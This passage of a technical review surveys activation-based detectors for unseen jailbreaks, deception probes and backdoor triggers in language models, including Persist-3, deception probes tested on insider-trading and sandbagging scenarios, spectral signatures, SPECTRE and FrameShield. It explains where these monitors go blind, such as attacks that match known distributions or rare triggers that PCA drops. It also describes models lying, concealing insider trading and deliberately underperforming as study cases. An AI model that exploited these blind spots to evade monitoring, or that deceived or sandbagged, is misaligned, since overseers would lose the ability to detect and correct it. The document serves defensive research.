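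2. For each known source, compute the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source's average. Then find the share p of the source's held-out prompts that lie at least as far away.
3. Average −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each source.
4. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits the stream best.
5. Raise an alarm if this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

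For prompts that come from a source, p is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and −log p averages about 1. The threshold in the main short-stream experiments was about 2.39. Ten prompts therefore raise an alarm only if the geometric mean of their p values is about 0.09 or less for every known source.

The researchers used eleven attack methods, two collections of harmful requests and four open-weight chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each of 330 runs, they held out one source and fitted the PCA, the averages and the threshold to the others. They then tested streams that switched from a known source to the held-out one, which should cause an alarm, and streams that switched between two known sources, which should not. They repeated this with four numbers of components:

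| Components | Detection of unseen sources | 95% interval | False alarms on switches between known sources | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.353 | 0.251–0.522 | 0.029 | 0.022–0.034 |
| 16 | 0.417 | 0.316–0.563 | 0.040 | 0.027–0.047 |
| 32 | 0.467 | 0.352–0.623 | 0.035 | 0.024–0.040 |
| 64 | 0.465 | 0.335–0.611 | 0.036 | 0.024–0.042 |

Detection rose by about 11 points between 8 and 32 components and then levelled off, while false alarms hardly changed. The paper concludes that keeping very few components discards information that separates new sources from known ones, and that keeping more than 32 brings no further gain. The second conclusion is supported only up to 64 components, since the comparison has no full-width version. A signal spread thinly over several hundred later components would not show up in this table.

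The intervals for detection all overlap, and the paper treats the differences as descriptive. The intervals are wide mainly because some attack methods are much easier to detect than others. Every row uses the same eleven methods, so much of this variation should cancel out when rows are compared, and the rise from 8 to 32 components could be real despite the overlap. An interval for the difference would be more informative. The results are also noisy across data splits. When the researchers divided the same prompts differently between training and testing, detection with 32 components fell from 0.467 to 0.414, about as much as it changed between 16 and 32 components.

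How the monitor used the components mattered more than how many there were. SR-DKW uses the same 32 components as Persist-3 but accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last few prompts. On streams of 1,000 prompts, it detected 0.648 of the switches to unseen sources, compared with 0.458 for Persist-3, and raised fewer false alarms on switches between known sources. Much of what Persist-3 missed could therefore be detected from the compressed activations.

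There are some changes that neither method can detect. The paper proves that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known source, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell the two apart, however many prompts it processes. This happens whenever the two sources have the same distribution in the compressed space, even if they differ greatly in the discarded subspace. The guarantee on p-values for known sources still holds in that case, so a team that checked only the false alarm rate would find nothing wrong.

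The experiments are consistent with this result but do not show how often it matters. For each held-out source, the researchers measured how far the average evidence against its closest known source exceeded the threshold. Across the eleven attack methods, this margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. A strong correlation is expected because the alarm depends on the same evidence. The correlation also does not show whether the hard-to-detect methods would have stood out in the discarded directions.

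Persist-3 separates new attacks from old ones, rather than attacks from benign prompts. It fits PCA only to attacks, so the leading components capture how attacks differ from each other. If every jailbreak shifts activations by the same amount along one direction, relative to benign prompts, that shift adds no variance among the jailbreaks, and PCA may drop the direction. Persist-3 would lose nothing, but an ordinary attack detector that reused the same components could lose its best signal.

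The paper also tested Persist-3 as an addition to two existing guardrails, in a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat. The share of successful attacks intercepted rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with one guardrail and from 30.4% to 37.4% with the other, assuming that closer review stops every attack it receives. The streams contained only attack prompts, so the replay could not measure the effect on ordinary users. A stream of benign prompts might also match none of the known attack sources and so raise an alarm.

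### Deception probes in new settings

The setting can change as well as the attack. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception in one kind of scenario and tested them in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged its layer 15 activations over its response tokens.

The training data were role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. After removing ambiguous responses, the researchers had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They tested on three other datasets:

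- Insider Trading Report, in which the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used insider information
- Insider Trading Confirm, in which the model has already hidden its use of insider information and someone asks it to confirm that it used none
- Sandbagging, in which instructions tell the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

A logistic-regression probe trained on the full activations from role-play data had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on each test dataset's own labels, but using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. These components therefore contained most of the information needed for classification, and the role-play probe had learned the wrong weights for the new settings.

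To find out whether some of the components transferred better than others, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. Each time, train a probe on the role-play data and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the new setting.
3. Keep the component that helps most.
4. Repeat until no component improves the AUROC by more than 0.001.

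The greedy search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. On examples held out from the search, the AUROC was 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and 0.832 for Sandbagging. Probes on the same number of top-variance components matched the greedy search on Insider Trading Confirm, where the full activation already worked well, but did far worse on the other two datasets.

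A team could not use the greedy search against an unknown attack, because the search needs labelled examples from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars present it as an upper bound. Its results may also overstate how much deception in different settings has in common. Because the components are uncorrelated in the training data, leaving one out has little effect on the weights of the others, so the search mostly selects which of the weights learned from role-play to keep. Even if the signs of those weights were random with respect to the new setting, about half would be correct by chance, and the labels would help the search find them.

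One of the paper's control experiments fits this explanation. The researchers ranked components by how heavily a probe trained on the new setting relied on them, then trained a role-play probe on the top-ranked components. It did worse than guessing on Sandbagging. The components separated the classes in that setting, but some of the weights learned from role-play must have had the wrong sign.

A second selection method used no data from the new settings, which makes its results stronger evidence. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest coordinates and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, both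 times.

| Input to the probe | Labels from the new setting? | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The 19 chosen components closed 78% of the gap between the full activation and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. They did far better than the first 19 components on both datasets. The other 81 components did worse than the chosen 19 on all three datasets.

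Even with these gains, a detector may miss most positives at the false positive rates that deployment requires. If the scores were Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, raising AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 would raise recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 6% to about 26%. On Sandbagging, recall would rise only from about 3% to 4%.

The descriptions suggest why the selection helped. Component 62, which scored 6, contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details. Component 9, which scored 3, mostly contrasted talk of illness and leave with talk of projects. But the ratings didn't perfectly predict which components would be useful, since the greedy search chose component 9 for two of the three datasets.

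This study partly supports both sides of the dispute over PCA. A probe on 19 well-chosen components transferred better than one on all 4,096 numbers, so discarding directions can remove cues that work only in the training data. But variance was a poor guide to which directions to keep. The paper lists 35 selections from the greedy search that used all the labelled examples. Only 9 are among the first 32 components and 23 among the first 64, about as many as random picks from the 100 components would give. By contrast, 10 of the 15 components with the largest weights in the role-play probe are among the first 12.

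This result may not extend to other settings, because the study covers one model, one layer and one training dataset. The full-width probe used a single fixed penalty, and tuning that penalty might have improved transfer. With only 231 training examples, the later components depend heavily on which examples the dataset contains, so another set of role-play scenarios could produce quite different components. The search did not go beyond the hundredth component.

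### Backdoor triggers that are rare in the fitting data

PCA may fail to show a new attack even when the fitting data include a few examples of it, because rare examples add little to the variance. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) demonstrates this with a backdoored language model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger.

The researchers took 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 write a benign prompt with similar syntax for each. For each prompt, they recorded the activation after every layer at the point where the model begins its answer, and joined the activations into one long vector. They then fitted PCA to all the prompts without the trigger, together with either 313 or 10 harmful prompts containing it. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the fit included 313 of them, but not when it included only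 10.

Triggered prompts made up a third of the fitting data in one case and about 1.6% in the other, which had 10 of them. By the prevalence formula, the gap added about 14 times less variance in the second case, although it was the same size in both.

As with the plots of true and false statements, two components are too few to show that a detector using 64 components would have failed. The experiment does show that a plot can separate harmful from benign prompts cleanly without revealing a backdoor, since the harmful prompts with the trigger did not form a separate group.

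Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When positive examples fell from half of the data to 1%, the F1 score of a PCA detector fell from 0.695 to 0.038, and that of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.702 to 0.239. F1 falls when positives become rare even if the detector stays the same, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. A detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.04 when 1% of examples are positive, so this effect could explain the whole drop for PCA.

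Their own method avoids the problem by choosing directions from the model's weights instead of its activations. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and, for each of two weight matrices per layer, keeps the 20 leading singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions that fine-tuning changed most. The detector records the range of cosine similarities between ordinary activations and each direction, and flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range. Across various backdoored models, it flagged between 93 and 100% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate below 1%.

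This detector uses only a small set of directions, but it selects them without using the variance of activations or examples of the trigger. In its standard form, it needs the model's weights from before fine-tuning. It is also designed to find behaviour that fine-tuning added, so it may miss jailbreaks that exploit weaknesses the model already had.

### When the top component reveals the attack

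An older line of research uses PCA to find and remove rare malicious examples that an attacker has hidden in a training set. These examples are mislabelled and all carry a trigger.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and collect its activations for all examples with a given label. They find the first principal component of these activations and score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the network.

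They prove that this works if the poisoned examples are far enough away. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top direction then separates the groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The rarer the poison, the larger the gap must be:

| Share of poisoned examples | Gap between averages that guarantees separation |
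|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller gaps may also work. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. It performed worst on an attack that made the network classify aeroplanes as birds. When the researchers added poisoned images equal to 5% of the class, the method missed 57 of the 250, compared with 7 of the 500 when they added 10%.

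PCA worked here for two reasons that do not apply to a detector facing a new attack. The poisoned examples were already in the data used to fit PCA. The network had also trained on them, and that training favored a strong representation of the trigger because the trigger alone predicted the label. When Tran and colleagues applied the same method to the pixels instead of the activations, the signal was too weak. A language model has usually not been trained this way on a new jailbreak, so nothing guarantees a large shift in its activations.

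*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which re-examines the spectral signature method for code models, found that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Whitening before looking for the top direction

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses rare poison by whitening the activations first. The order matters because σ in the condition above reflects the direction with the most variance, even if the poison shifts activations along a direction with little variance.

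In the earlier example with 1% attacks, the attack direction had a total variance of 1.99, so PCA ranked it below 64 directions with a variance of 5. Rescaling every direction so that benign activations have a variance of 1 leaves the attack direction at 1.99 and gives every other direction a variance of 1, so PCA ranks the attack direction first.

This works only if the whitening uses the covariance of the clean data. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data would give the attack direction a variance of 1 too, so it would not stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) argues formally that all directions are equivalent after ordinary whitening, so PCA can find the poisoned one only by luck. Since the defender does not know which examples are clean, Hayase and colleagues estimate the clean average and covariance with robust statistics,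 which a small share of outliers cannot shift far. They report that the defence completely removed backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeeded, including cases where earlier methods could not detect the poison.

A team with trusted benign prompts could use the same idea on a deployed language model. It would whiten activations with the covariance of the benign prompts, then fit PCA to recent unlabelled traffic. The leading components would show where the traffic differs from the benign sample. Neither paper tests this on jailbreaks, and it would need a lot of data. With 1,000 whitened activations in 4,096 dimensions, the top direction would have a variance of about 9 by chance alone, which would hide an attack direction with a variance of 1.99. With 100,000 activations, the top variance expected by chance falls to about 1.4. Harmless new topics would also appear among the leading components,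 so someone would have to inspect them.

### Scoring the directions that PCA drops

Some detectors use PCA to identify the high-variance directions and then look for attacks in the remaining low-variance ones. The idea is that ordinary inputs rarely move far along those directions, so an input that does is suspicious. These detectors can be built without examples of the attack.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used PCA to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They fitted PCA to the pixels of ordinary images, whitened each new image and kept only its last coordinates (for CIFAR-10, the 2,500th onward out of 3,072). The detector's only input was the variance of these coordinates within an image. For one method of making adversarial images, the AUROC was 1.00 on handwritten digits,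 CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For a second method, which makes smaller changes step by step, it was 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet.

PCA truncation would have deleted the coordinates that made these images detectable. But pixels suit this kind of detection especially well. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so natural images contain little of the fine-grained variation that the last components measure. In the handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are always or almost always black, and any change there becomes very large after whitening. Language model activations may not have directions with such consistently low variance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, recounts later work that raised doubts about the detector's robustness, and Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves recommended combining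 several detectors.

FrameShield applies a similar score to jailbreaks. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, designed it for attacks that hide a harmful goal in an innocent-looking frame, such as a film script. They first train a small network to split each activation into two shorter vectors, one for the goal of the prompt and one for its framing. The training is contrastive and uses pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. The detector then works only with the framing vector v:

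1. Compute the average μ and the covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … and the variance λ along each.
3. Find the number r of leading components that together hold 80% of the variance.
4. Score a new prompt by the squared length of what remains after whitening and dropping those r components.
5. Flag the prompt if the score is above the 95th percentile expected for benign prompts.

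The score in step 4 is

s = Σ (uⱼ·(v − μ))² / λⱼ, summed over the components j after the first r.

If this were summed over all components, it would be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the benign average. FrameShield therefore keeps the part of that distance that a detector using the first r components would lose.

If benign framing vectors are roughly Gaussian, s follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number m of remaining directions. The threshold then follows from a formula. The same formula shows what it costs not to know the direction of an attack in advance. Suppose an attack shifts the whitened vector by 5 along one of the remaining directions:

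| Remaining directions m | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

A linear probe aligned with the direction of the shift would catch over 99.9% in every row. The residual score adds up the noise of all m directions, and in a large space this noise hides a shift that is easy to see along its own axis. Farzam and colleagues observed something similar in practice. The length of the framing vector had little effect on how well the network separated goal from framing, but it had a noticeable effect on jailbreak detection. Compressing the activations with a learned method first can therefore help even a detector that relies on the discarded subspace.

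The researchers compared two versions with JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, on eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. The version that reads the last layer had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield, and did better on seven of the eight models. The version that reads the layer with the best separation had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94 and did better on all eight, but choosing that layer requires labelled harmful prompts. Both versions differ from JBShield in representation as well as scoring rule, so the residual score may not account for all of the improvement.

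These results also only partly test detection of unseen attacks, because the network that extracts the framing was trained on both harmful and benign prompts, and the main test used prompts from the same collection. A framing style unlike any in that collection could disappear when the network compresses the activation, before the detector computes a residual.

The threshold did not always give the false-alarm rate that the formula predicts. On Llama-2-7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70, which together imply that benign prompts correctly let through made up only about 9% of the test set. If about half of the test prompts were benign, as the scores on other models imply, the detector flagged roughly 80% of them instead of the intended 5%. Rippel and colleagues had a similar problem with their detector of image defects. Setting the threshold on held-out benign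 prompts would correct for errors in the formula, but unfamiliar kinds of benign prompts could still cause false alarms.
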